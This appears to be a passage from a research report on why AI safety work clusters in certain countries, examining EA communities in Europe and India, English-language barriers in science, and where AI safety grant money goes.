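Several Dutch AI safety organisations grew out of the country's EA community, which already had at least 30 respondents in the 2020 survey. By November 2023, safety groups were active at universities in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht, and HenningB and Herbert called the groups in their forum "EA-adjacent". Aithos, which does safety research, came out of an EA Netherlands retreat in 2024. The Dutch Network for AI Safety came from the same community and launched at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, which EA Netherlands co-hosted. EA Netherlands also held three co-working days for people in AI safety, and only 9% of the 44 attendees were new to EA. That is probably partly because EA Netherlands used its own mailing list, but the two communities in Amsterdam still seem to be largely the same people.

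PauseAI has a different origin. It campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems until somebody can show that they are safe. PauseAI's *About Us* says that Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. He had been the chief executive of a Dutch IT company, according to Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, the programme for a public debate in Amsterdam. PauseAI credits no EA group with its founding, though within six months it was taking part in the coordination forum with the EA-adjacent groups. A count of Dutch safety organisations made after that would have included it among the EA groups, however Meindertsma came to the subject.

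Germany is harder to explain by EA. SAIGE, a national organisation that trains people for AI safety work, started in January 2026, more than ten years after Germany entered the survey's top five. Its director pays for it personally. Sixty-nine people applied for the 22 mentoring places in its first cohort. SAIGE claims that virtually none of Germany's best technical talent goes into the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work, and that this talent goes into traditional industry instead. SAIGE is looking for funders, so it has an interest in saying this, but the staff list is consistent with the claim. SAIGE's description of itself mentions no EA group. Its director came from Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, and its technical lead had founded a regional group, AI Safety Saarland.

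Other German safety work has developed around policy and the state. Fox and Leicht of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, argued for a government institute in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (2025) ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute"). They pointed out that Germany and Italy were the only members of the international network of safety institutes that had not set one up. The government has since announced plans for an institute, which LawAI, a research organisation on law and AI, describes as having a remit that covers the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks. Such an institute can hire civil servants and security specialists who have never been to an EA meeting. If it were half the size of Britain's AI Security Institute, it would increase the staff listed in continental Europe outside the European AI Office by more than half.

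Estonia is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a country with many effective altruists will have many AI safety jobs. EA Estonia's *Effective Altruism Estonia* lists active groups in Tallinn and Tartu. The group has held AI safety evenings, but these don't employ researchers. The invitation to the second, *AI turvalisuse aruteluõhtu*, proposed a discussion of how to govern AI agents and expressed hope that the meetings would become monthly. Universities and the research council have a more ambitious plan. Digital Watch's *Tallinn University of Technology leads European consortium in establishing AI safety center* describes a proposed centre for safe and trustworthy AI, concerned with correctness, security and ethical deployment, which are topics in the broad safety literature. According to Baltic News' *IT researchers*, the team was making its second attempt to win European Commission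 funding.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on AI risk, is also from Estonia. Readers of the forum post wondered whether his interest explained the size of the Estonian community. One of them replied that, as far as he knew, Tallinn had not given significant sums to EA community building there. Estonia has only about 1.4 million people, so it would have few safety organisations under any of the competing explanations, and the community's most committed members may well be working in London or Berkeley.

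### France: fewer members, more organisation

France is strong in machine learning, and Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI all have offices there. Its EA community, however, is smaller than that of the Netherlands. France has nearly four times the population, yet it sent fewer people to the London conference and had fewer respondents in the 2024 survey. If the number of EA members determined how much safety work a country does, France would do less of it than the Netherlands.

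France has at least as much. EffiSciences, a non-profit that mobilises scientists against global risks, dates from January 2022, and Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, set out what it did in its first year of safety work:

- Talks on AI risk reached about 250 students, of whom around 10 stayed in touch.
- An accredited university course had 40 students, and 5 of them wanted to go further.
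- Two ten-day residential bootcamps, called ML4Good, had 36 participants, and 16 became highly involved in the field.

The bootcamp students had already shown more interest than the people who came to a talk, so the formats' success rates are not directly comparable. Dana and colleagues counted 43 highly engaged people in all, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents. Their definition of "highly engaged" was generous and included people who wrote blog posts or were still studying. The numbers are EffiSciences' own estimates of its effect.

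CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, branched off in March 2024. Within about a year it had eight employees, taught at two of the country's leading universities and contributed to the code of practice for the European Union's AI law. EffiSciences also helped organisers in Germany and Switzerland run their own versions of the bootcamp. Germany therefore adopted one of its main ways of training safety researchers from France, which has far fewer EA members.

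Effective altruism still came before these organisations in France. According to a funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, Florent Berthet co-founded and ran EA France before running EffiSciences and later CeSIA's operations. Jérémy Andréoletti, another co-founder of EffiSciences, says in his EA Forum profile that he also helped start an EA group at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a family of four elite universities. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, an essay by a field-builder, describes how students from the four ENS universities joined together and worked at national level from the start. A few founders with EA backgrounds seem to have mattered more than the size of the community behind them.

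Even this does not prove that EA groups caused the French safety work. The same students may have read about AI risk online and started both an EA group and a safety organisation because it worried them. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the founders when and where they first took AI risk seriously. The established hubs also played a part in France. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, taught on training programmes in London and Berkeley, according to his website.

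French organisers met the same obstacle as the Dutch. Dana and colleagues struggled to get students to take the last step into research, mainly because many could not find a first internship in safety. Students on the university course found no relevant internships in France. The essay on European coordination describes London as the only significant hub in Europe and says British rules have made it harder for other Europeans to work there. A member in Paris or Groningen can hear the argument, take the course and attend the conference close to home, but often has to emigrate to be paid for the work.

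EA's role as host may also put some people off. According to the same essay, much of the discussion of AI safety in Europe takes place at EA groups and conferences, and organisers cannot advertise an EA conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference. The essay recommends separating the two communities more clearly. European researchers and field-builders launched the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) in 2023 because groups in the region had little contact with one another. ENAIS could help separate the communities, but according to the essay it has too little funding to do so on a large scale.

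### Wealth and good English as rival explanations

The Netherlands, Germany and Estonia are all fairly rich, and their graduates mostly read English well. These advantages may produce both EA groups and safety researchers, with the groups themselves contributing little to the number of researchers. There is good evidence for the first half of this explanation. Another reader of *Number of EAs per capita by country* plotted members per million people in the 2022 survey against GDP per head, and found that GDP per head predicted most of the variation. Estonia had far more members than its income would predict, and the United States had fewer.

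Wealth explains much less about the differences among rich countries. The Netherlands is somewhat richer than Germany, but hardly by enough to account for three or four times as many members per head. France and Germany have similar incomes, and Germany had the larger EA delegation in London, yet France built a national safety organisation several years before SAIGE. Income can explain why a country has a movement at all and why so few members live in Africa, but not which rich countries turned members into safety staff. The French founders and the shortage of posts are better candidates for explaining that.

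English is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the English-speaking ones had about 4.0 EA respondents per million people in 2022 and the others about 3.0, by one reader's calculation. Some of that difference must come from income, since the second group includes Mexico and Turkey. People can clearly join without growing up with English, but they may need to be able to read it, because the Dutch, Germans and Estonians in the movement had little choice but to read its literature in English. The 2024 survey also found that highly ranked universities in non-English-speaking countries had somewhat fewer former students among respondents than their rank would predict. This could reflect where organisers went as much as language, since outreach has focused on places like Oxford and Harvard.

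The French groups show that some of the work can be done in another language. CeSIA's university course is on YouTube in French, EffiSciences wrote the slides for its one-day course in French, and a French video that CeSIA's staff had advised on got more than three million views. Dana and colleagues nevertheless recommended running the bootcamps in English and opening them to candidates from other countries, and they were impressed by the people who applied. French was enough to interest students in the subject, but a camp meant to recruit the best people from several countries needed a common language.

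## India: a test of the language explanation

Most people who join the AI safety network from a non-English-speaking country have to work in English, which may put them at a disadvantage. They may need longer to read and write, and listeners may find them less convincing because of their accent or pauses. Some ideas also have no settled translation, so people who understand them in English can struggle to explain them to colleagues at home.

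Language barriers could hold individual researchers back without explaining why some countries have many members in the network and others few. India helps test whether they explain that difference. Its universities teach science and engineering largely in English and its researchers publish in English, so language alone should keep few of them out.

### Reading and writing in a second language

The most thorough measurements come from environmental science. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 researchers of eight nationalities between June and October 2021. They chose the nationalities to separate the effect of language from that of national income. English is an official language in Britain and Nigeria, while English proficiency is moderate in Spain, Bolivia and Ukraine and low in Japan, Bangladesh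 and Nepal. Each group includes one rich country and at least one lower-middle-income country.

Everyone in the sample had published at least one paper in English as first author. Respondents reported how long they had spent on the last paper they read, the last article they drafted and the last talk they prepared. Non-native speakers also estimated how long each task would have taken in their first language. Amano and colleagues compared the groups, allowing for national income and for how many English papers each person had published.

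| Cost | Native speakers | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper in English | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to draft a paper in English | – | 51% | 30% |
| Has had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often or always has to improve the English during revision | 3% | 43% | 43% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk in English | – | 94% | 38% |

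The figures for reading, drafting and rejection apply to researchers with only one English paper. At that stage, someone from a low-proficiency country who reads 200 papers a year spends about 19 more working days on them than a native speaker. Later in their careers, non-native speakers no longer need extra time for drafting, but they still need it for talks. About 30% of early-career researchers from Japan and Spain said they often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language barrier, and about half said they avoided giving talks.

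Non-native speakers estimated that they would have read and drafted faster in their first language than native speakers did in English. This suggests that using English slowed them down, though they were estimating times for a task they had never done. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up research or never published in English, so the true burden is probably greater.

The same selection may explain why drafting papers and giving talks seem to be harder for people from countries with moderate English proficiency than for people from countries with low proficiency. Amano and colleagues suggest that in poorer countries, only those who could afford an English-language education may have become researchers. If that is true of India, language excludes many Indians at school, before they could apply for a fellowship, and would do little to explain why those who become AI researchers rarely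 join the safety network.

The survey had no Indian respondents. Its Nigerian respondents look like the nearest match, but those in the analysis had probably learned English at home, while most Indian researchers learned it at school. The analysis kept only people who had learned one of six languages at home, and English was the only one of the six widely spoken in Nigeria. Amano and colleagues also warn that the size of the costs may differ between disciplines, and nobody seems to have run a comparable survey in AI.

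Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) later used the same responses to compare publication counts in *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*. With career length, gender, income and discipline held equal, their model implies that researchers from low-proficiency countries had published about a third fewer papers in English than native speakers. Researchers from lower-middle-income countries had published about a quarter fewer than those from rich ones. When the count included papers in other languages, the language gap vanished for the low-proficiency group, and researchers from lower-middle-income countries had published more than those from rich ones. Non-native speakers were doing as much research, but some of it was published in places that English-language indexes do not cover.

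Both gaps matter for India, because a researcher in Pune may have excellent English and still have less money for equipment, travel and editing. Amano and colleagues also found that non-native speakers who had lived longer in English-speaking countries published more in English. This may be because they had better English or because they had better access to collaborators.

### Whether AI tools have reduced the cost

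The survey predates ChatGPT by about a year, and few respondents used machine translation. Researchers with weaker English have since taken up AI writing tools faster than others. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers. The share rose from about 4% to 19% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from about 6% to 17% in the others. Their method flagged 4–6% of sentences before ChatGPT existed, so the increases are more informative than the levels. The share rose by ten percentage points in Chinese papers and by 3.5 points in Dutch papers.

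*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) compared the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million articles with those of American articles in the same field and year. AI-assisted papers from non-English-speaking countries became more similar in style to American ones. The effect was strongest when all the authors worked in one country whose language is very different from English.

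Researchers who use the tools also seem to write more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracked researchers' output using 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024. After the first sign of AI help, output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that the tools caused these increases, since people may start using AI just as they enter a productive period. They also left out the core AI fields, to avoid confusing the effect with the boom in AI research, so their results do not cover the people most likely to join AI safety.

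Writing in English has probably become easier, but this may help outsiders less than it appears. Good prose used to be a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among AI-assisted manuscripts, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published, while the opposite was true of other manuscripts. They therefore expect some editors to rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. The same could happen in AI safety, where an unknown person in Hyderabad could once attract attention with a well-written post on LessWrong. If every applicant can submit polished English, selectors may give more weight to whether they already know the applicant.

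AI tools might also remove a reason to work with foreigners. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, studied all 109,393 research articles published in the journal *PLOS ONE* from 2019 to 2025. They classified authors by workplace, so researchers at Indian universities count as non-native speakers. Non-native speakers' papers used to be shorter, but the gap shrank by 39%. The share of their papers with a co-author in an English-speaking country also fell, from 17.8% to 12.2%. Part of that fall may come from a change in who publishes in the journal. Between 2022 and 2025, papers with a first author in Asia rose by half while those from non-Anglophone Europe fell by a quarter. If Asian authors had always had fewer co-authors in English-speaking countries, this shift would lower the average.

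The spread of these tools also allows a rough before-and-after test. If slow writing had been keeping people out of the network, more of them should have joined once help became nearly free. But respondents to the EA survey have not spread to other countries any faster since 2022. The test is weak, because engagement with the movement's programmes fell over the same period and careers take years to change.

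### Speaking English in the network

Writing tools help less in conversation, and much of the network's recruiting happens in interviews, at conferences and over lunch. Amano told Times Higher Education that native speakers cut in while others are still composing a question in their heads. He added that his team could measure effort but not embarrassment or anxiety. Some organisers in other fields are experimenting with translation. According to Information Matters' *Breaking Down Language Barriers to Reduce Information Privilege in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a taskforce is working with two information-systems conferences to offer AI-translated papers in their proceedings, which helps with reading but not with conversation.

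EA Global conferences and many AI safety workshops run mainly in English without routine interpretation, according to *How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration*, a question on the EA Forum. Its writer proposed an organisation to train interpreters in AI safety terms, and asked whether anyone had measured how many people the language barrier excludes. No such measurement seems to exist.

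Accents are a separate problem from fluency. Lev-Ari and Keysar found that people believed unfamiliar statements less when they heard them in a foreign accent, and suggested that speech seems less true when it is harder to process. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) tested this explanation. Participants heard unknown statements in either a native or a foreign accent, did an unrelated task, and then judged the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. People usually rate a repeated statement as truer because it has become easier to process. If a foreign accent made statements harder to process, it should have changed the size of this effect, but the effect was similar for both accents.

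Prejudice against foreign speakers could also play a part. In *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews*, non-native eyewitnesses remembered events about as accurately as native speakers, yet observers judged them less credible. This makes it less likely that speaking clearly is enough to be believed. The observers were untrained members of the public, and a grantmaker who reads an applicant's research may be less likely to make the same mistake. Even so, an engineer from Chennai who has studied in English since childhood would still sound foreign in Berkeley. India is therefore a good test of whether reading and writing in English keep people out, but a poorer test of whether accents do.

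Non-native speakers within EA describe similar experiences. A French organiser who helps to run the movement in Switzerland has argued that people who express themselves less exactly in English seem less clever, and so find it harder to get hired or heard. The organiser was afraid to make this point to a mostly native-speaking audience in Boston, but many of them agreed with it. The organiser also once heard that a Swiss project was hard to assess because nobody knew how selective it was, a problem American projects did not have. That obstacle came from unfamiliarity rather than language.

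Other members of the movement disagree about how much this matters. One argued that clear English is among the most important skills in most professional EA jobs, so native speakers will naturally hold more of them, much as tall people are over-represented in basketball. Another answered that academics and start-up founders need English about as much, and that those groups seem to include more people with other first languages. Neither offered figures, but the comparison with academia is fair, since researchers from China, Japan and Germany publish in English but have little presence in the network.

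The argument about jargon is similar. Someone who had taught students in China advised forum writers to picture a 22-year-old reader in Shenzhen or Mumbai and drop their in-group vocabulary. Someone else objected that native speakers have to learn the jargon too. A term like "corrigibility" (how readily people can correct or shut down an AI system) is as new to a student in Ohio as to one in Mumbai. But the student in Mumbai may be learning the term while also following fast speech and checking her grammar, and she may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar word is jargon or ordinary English.

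The survey of environmental scientists supports a position between the two. Native speakers also have to learn the technical terms in scientific papers, but researchers from countries with low English proficiency still took up to 91% longer to read the papers, so shared jargon does not cancel the disadvantage. Whether jargon makes the disadvantage worse is unknown, because the survey did not compare technical texts with plain ones.

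Vocabulary is a bigger obstacle for people explaining AI risk in languages other than English. A translator preparing a school poster in Hausa, which has over 60 million native speakers, needed a whole sentence for "deepfake" and found no word for "prompt" in its technical sense. Such gaps make public outreach slower and less exact, but they should matter less for recruiting researchers in India, who already discuss machine learning in English. The poor coverage of languages like Hausa in AI safety testing is a separate problem because it affects whom AI systems protect, not who joins the network.

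### India in the network

India's share of the network seems to be even smaller than its share of safety papers. The 2024 EA survey had about 73 respondents from India, Brazil, China and the Philippines combined. Even if all of them had lived in India, it would have had only 0.05 respondents per million people, compared with 6.7 in the Netherlands.

Most Indians do not speak English, so a fairer comparison counts only those who do. About 130 million people reported speaking English in India's 2011 census. India therefore had at most 0.6 respondents per million English speakers, still less than a tenth of the Dutch rate.

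The count of safety staff gives a similar result. If the listed staff were spread in proportion to each country's AI papers, India would have about 110 full-time equivalents. The list includes staff in China, where researchers use much less English in daily work, but no organisation clearly based in India. An Indian group would normally have a website in English, so the compiler is less likely to have missed it than a Chinese one. India's absence is therefore better evidence of a real shortage than China's low number. Some of the remote organisations on the list may employ people in India, but probably fewer than 110.

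Indian organisers have begun to build a local community, mostly through volunteers and online courses:

- The founder of AI Safety India, Raj, aims to build both EA and AI safety in the country. He is also a fellow of SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors.
- AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)* describes a free ten-week online course planned for the summer of 2025, with groups of five to ten people and a final project. It was open to applicants from any country.
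- Prasad, an organiser at EA India, coordinates alignment field-building there with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* brought together organisations and researchers working on the subject in India. The page shows 107 people registered and three places left.

These groups are very small for a country with 1.4 billion people. Two of the four have direct ties to EA, as the Dutch groups do, which mildly supports the explanation based on the movement's geography. The movement's donors have long paid for health and poverty programmes in India, but this seems to have brought in few Indian members.

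The Indian government and universities have more resources, though they mostly work on safety in the broad sense. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued for a national AI safety institute and noted that safety is already the "seventh pillar" of the government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. By December 2024 the debate had moved on to how to set up the institute, and Tech Policy Press's *India's AI Safety Institute* compared the British and American models. IndiaAI invited proposals for work on safe and trusted AI that month, received more than 400 and chose five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Selects Five Nationwide Projects to Strengthen Safe and Trusted AI*. *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, a project by two students, Basotia and Kashyap, is collecting cases of harm from AI in Indian education and lending, which global tests often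 miss.

The 400 proposals show that many people in India will apply to work on safety when someone offers funding. They do not show how many care about severe risks from advanced AI, since "trusted AI" also covers bias and explainability. There are also anecdotal signs of interest in the network's own ideas. Staff at a European summer school on rationality, the way of thinking that LessWrong promotes, have mentioned many Indian applicants over the years, and others have noticed Indian-sounding names among new LessWrong users.

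All these measures are based on where people live, so they leave out Indians who have joined the network abroad. There may be many of them, because large numbers of Indian engineers study and work in the United States. Nobody seems to have published a count of network members by country of origin. If Indians are common among members abroad, the shortage in India must have mostly local causes.

### What language can and cannot explain

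India has few members in the network despite its good English, so language cannot be the main reason it has so few. Language also poorly explains the difference between India and the Netherlands or Estonia. France also counts against the language explanation, since its graduates tend to speak English less well than Dutch graduates, yet it has built at least as much safety organisation as the Netherlands.

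Weak English may still be a serious barrier elsewhere. The Indian case shows that researchers can know English and still not join these networks, but it doesn't show how many more Japanese or Chinese researchers would join if they could read a forum post in half the time. Measuring that would require comparing researchers in the same country who differ in their English, or offering the same course in two languages and tracking what the students do afterwards. The second study would be fairly cheap because EA and AI safety groups already run many courses.

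Language can explain a good deal about individuals. Suppose two equally able graduates, one in London and one in Osaka, apply for the same fellowship. The graduate in Osaka has probably read fewer papers for the same effort, prepared longer for the interview and attended fewer conferences where she might have met a selector. An AI tool can now correct her written application, but she still has to answer interview questions aloud in English. These disadvantages reduce her chances even if the number of AI safety researchers from Japan depends mostly on something else.

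### What else could hold India back

India differs from the Netherlands in several ways besides language, and the evidence does not separate their effects well. Income per head in the Netherlands is more than twenty times India's at market exchange rates, and richer countries tend to have more EA members per head. AI researchers in India earn far more than the average Indian, but they may find it harder than a Dutch graduate to spend six months on an unpaid project. The comparison of publication counts in environmental science suggests that income also affects research directly.

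Distance makes informal contact harder. Bangalore is twelve and a half hours ahead of San Francisco in summer, so an online talk at 6 p.m. in Berkeley starts at 6:30 the next morning in India. A graduate in Rotterdam can take a train to a conference in London, but one in Bangalore needs a long flight, a visa and probably a travel grant.

The lack of local employers seems the most damaging of these obstacles, because it would remain even if the others disappeared. A student in Bangalore can take BlueDot's course in English, join SPAR from home and read everything on the Alignment Forum. But the staff list includes no organisation in India where she could then apply, so she has to emigrate or take a job in another part of the software industry. Dutch and French graduates face a milder version of this problem because London is nearby.

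*AI Safety for Builders Hackathon*, a Manifund funding request, describes what one person has done in AI safety without such an employer. Ankur Pandey, who founded a software company, first encountered the field at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute event in 2013. He has since taken part in BlueDot's training, SPAR and AI Safety Camp (another remote research programme), and has organised safety events in India. His English and contacts were good enough for all of these, but he works as a consultant, and the request was for a single event, with $2,000 budgeted for the organiser's time.

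## Grants: where safety money went and what happened when it shrank

Ankur Pandey posted his request on Manifund, one of the few funders for people who work on AI safety outside companies and governments. If a shortage of such funding keeps people in Bangalore or São Paulo out of AI safety networks, membership there should grow when grants arrive and shrink when they end.

### Who pays for independent safety work

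Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's page *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed more than $450 million in spending on AI risk to date, across about 310 grants. Its public grants in 2025 alone came to about $400 million, although that figure also includes a fund for other global catastrophic risks.

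The table gives estimates for AI safety alone, based on public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | – | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | – | $100 million |
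| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | $250 million |

These funders gave roughly $540 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. They are forecast to give about $1.75 billion in 2026, with Coefficient's share falling to 57%. The forecasts are rough (Longview's is double what it moved in the first half of the year), and some money is counted twice because funders sometimes give through one another. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct its blind spots.

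The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from the Estonian donor Jaan Tallinn, and most of its grants aim to reduce existential risk from AI. Longview advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, is the only funder in the table based in a non-English-speaking country. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It probably pays out about $3 million a year now, but it has not published a payout report in a long time and its payments may be late.

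Smaller funders matter more to newcomers than their totals suggest. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million and Manifund's was about $26,000. Manifund publishes its applications, can pay within days and lets individual "regrantors" choose what to support. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, established funders are well suited to large grants, repeat recipients and people already in their networks, but many independent researchers and small projects fall below their threshold. The post promotes a public database meant to fill that gap, so its writers have a reason to emphasize the problem.

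Governments have recently begun giving grants too. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. In February 2026 the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 awards and a total of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute also gave 20 smaller grants, of up to £200,000 each, to protect infrastructure and social systems, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. This money may be less steady than private grants. In February the institute promised another round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

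### Which countries the grants go to

Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants. A convenient sample is a list of 25 that Open Philanthropy published under the heading of AI risk. They total $29.6 million, including $1,650,000 for research at the University of Texas at Austin, an amount that is missing from the list but that Open Philanthropy gives elsewhere. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates several of the other grants to December 2024, so the sample probably runs from then to the spring of 2025.

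The table below groups them by the recipient's main base, which is a measure of residence and not of origin.

| Recipient's base | Grants | Share of grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | 68% | $15.7 million | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 12% | $8.9 million | 30% |
| Australia | 1 | 4% | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Continental Europe | 2 | 8% | $0.6 million | 2% |
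| Several countries or unclear | 2 | 8% | $3.9 million | 13% |

English-speaking countries received 84% of the grants and 85% of the money. No recipient is clearly in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The two grants to continental Europe went to Training for Good, for a fellowship in European technology policy, and to ML4Good, a series of bootcamps that began in France. The location is unclear for Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risks, and Timaeus, a research group with staff in several countries.

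The four biggest grants, to Oxford, Epoch AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, make up 55% of the money, so a few decisions have a large effect on these shares. Epoch AI counts as American, but many of its staff work elsewhere. If its two grants moved to the last row of the table, the American share of the money would fall to 39% and the share of all English-speaking countries to 71%, while continental Europe would still have only 2%.

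Other periods look similar. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists ten grants from July to October 2024, worth $11.1 million. One grant, of $662,378, went to a group based in continental Europe, the Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe. Good Ventures also lists 13 AI-risk grants from June 2025, worth $29.2 million, though there were probably more that month. The only one that clearly went to a non-English-speaking country was $20,000 for the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Across all 48 grants, recipients clearly based in non-English-speaking countries received 1.8% of the money.

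In the sample of 25, five recipients had two grants each: GovAI, Epoch AI, SecureBio, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley. GovAI received another $2.8 million in June 2025, and Berkeley received two more grants that month. These repeat grants support the claim that large funders favour recipients they already know, though a funder satisfied with earlier work would also fund the same recipients again.

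### What the grant lists leave out

The sample's biggest omission is field-building, because the funder usually lists it under a different heading. In June 2025 Good Ventures recorded $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact under global catastrophic risks, almost as much as all 25 grants in the sample combined. ML4Good received $954,911 under the same heading, nearly seven times its grant in the sample. Open Philanthropy also made a field-building grant of about $1 million to ARENA, a British programme that trains engineers for alignment work. Adding the field-building grants listed for June 2025 raises continental Europe's share of that month's money only from under 0.1% to just under 2%, because BlueDot's large grant went to London.

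Some of the safety money recorded under other headings does reach other countries. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave Epistea, an organisation in Prague, $200,000 for an AI safety conference and recorded the grant under capacity building. Anyone who counts only grants under the AI-risk heading would therefore conclude that the funder gives nothing to the Czech Republic.

Regranting also makes some recipients harder to trace. In January 2025 Good Ventures awarded $602,000 towards the running costs of EA Funds, which manages the Long-Term Future Fund. A researcher in Jakarta could receive money from that fund without appearing in Coefficient's records.

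Money for travel and stipends is usually part of a larger grant. The sample includes $660,000 for MATS, which Open Philanthropy describes as funding one winter cohort's research projects. The grant counts as American, although some of the fellows came to Berkeley from abroad. If a programme in California spent a tenth of its money on bringing in researchers from Nigeria, the public record would not show it.

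The entries can also be misleading. Berkeley's InterACT Lab received $775,000 through the university and $59,400 through a non-profit that supports it, so one laboratory counts as two American grants. A grant of $517,693 went to Cambridge in America, an American charity that raises money for the University of Cambridge in England. Coefficient also does not publish all of its grants. These errors and omissions could move the American and British shares by several percentage points, but they would have to be very large, and all in one direction, to bring the share going to non-English-speaking countries anywhere near their share of AI research.

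### Whether money creates researchers or follows them

The sample matches the staff list fairly well. The United States has 50% of the network's staff and 53% of the money, and the United Kingdom has 26% of the staff and 30% of the money. Continental Europe has about 6% of the staff, excluding officials at the European AI Office, and 2% of the money. This fits the funding explanation, but it would also fit if funders go where researchers already are.

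If a donor funds 50 researchers in Berkeley and none in Bogotá, the grant record would be the same whether 50 people in Bogotá had wanted to work on safety but gave up for lack of pay, or nobody there had heard of the subject and there was no one to fund.

Rejected applications would help tell these cases apart, because they show who sought money and did not get it. The best public evidence comes from the Alignment Project, for which the UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 60 projects came from 8 countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At least 34 countries therefore had applicants but no funded projects.

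Chance could explain much of that result, so it is weaker evidence of unmet demand than it sounds. About 7.5% of applications succeeded. If judges treated every application equally, a country that sent five would have had a 68% chance of winning nothing, and one that sent twenty a 21% chance. Many of the 42 countries may have sent only a few, and the institute's announcement does not give the number from each. Still, people in dozens of countries applied for alignment money, which weakens the idea that nobody outside the hubs is interested.

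A better study would follow the 41 applicants who were shortlisted but not funded. They had persuaded the institute that their ideas were relevant and feasible, so they resemble the winners more than the other applicants do. If most of them had left alignment research two years later while the winners had stayed, lack of money would look like a real cause of leaving. If they had found other funding and carried on, money would matter less. But the group is too small to compare countries.

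Data on refusals also leave out everyone who never applied. Someone in Lima may not know that the Long-Term Future Fund exists, or may assume that it funds only people with friends in Berkeley. A regional call for proposals could reach such people. To test this, a funder could announce money for one region but not for a similar one, and count how many people in each were working on safety before the announcement and three years later. Coefficient Giving's recent calls were not designed this way. For example, its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited individuals and organisations from anywhere in the world to apply by January 2026.

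The IndiaAI call is the closest to a regional call for proposals. It drew half as many proposals from one country as the Alignment Project received from 42 countries, though its subject was broader. Many of the applicants had probably been doing similar work already, so the call may have relabeled existing projects.

A country can also have no grants on record even when funders are willing to pay, because organizations there do not want the money or cannot accept it. A recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round said that many think tanks outside the United States avoid Good Ventures' money so as not to seem under American influence, and that some projects in China can take donations only from Chinese citizens.

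### Latin America when money was plentiful

In Latin America, funding for safety groups arrived and then shrank within a short time, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The region's oldest current safety groups date from 2022. Much of what is known about the following months comes from a mid-2023 account by an organiser of Condor Camp, a Brazilian project that looked for talented university students and introduced them to existential risks. The organiser drew on the camp and on conversations with dozens of people who ran similar projects in low- and middle-income countries. Many of those projects were EA groups with a wider purpose than AI safety.

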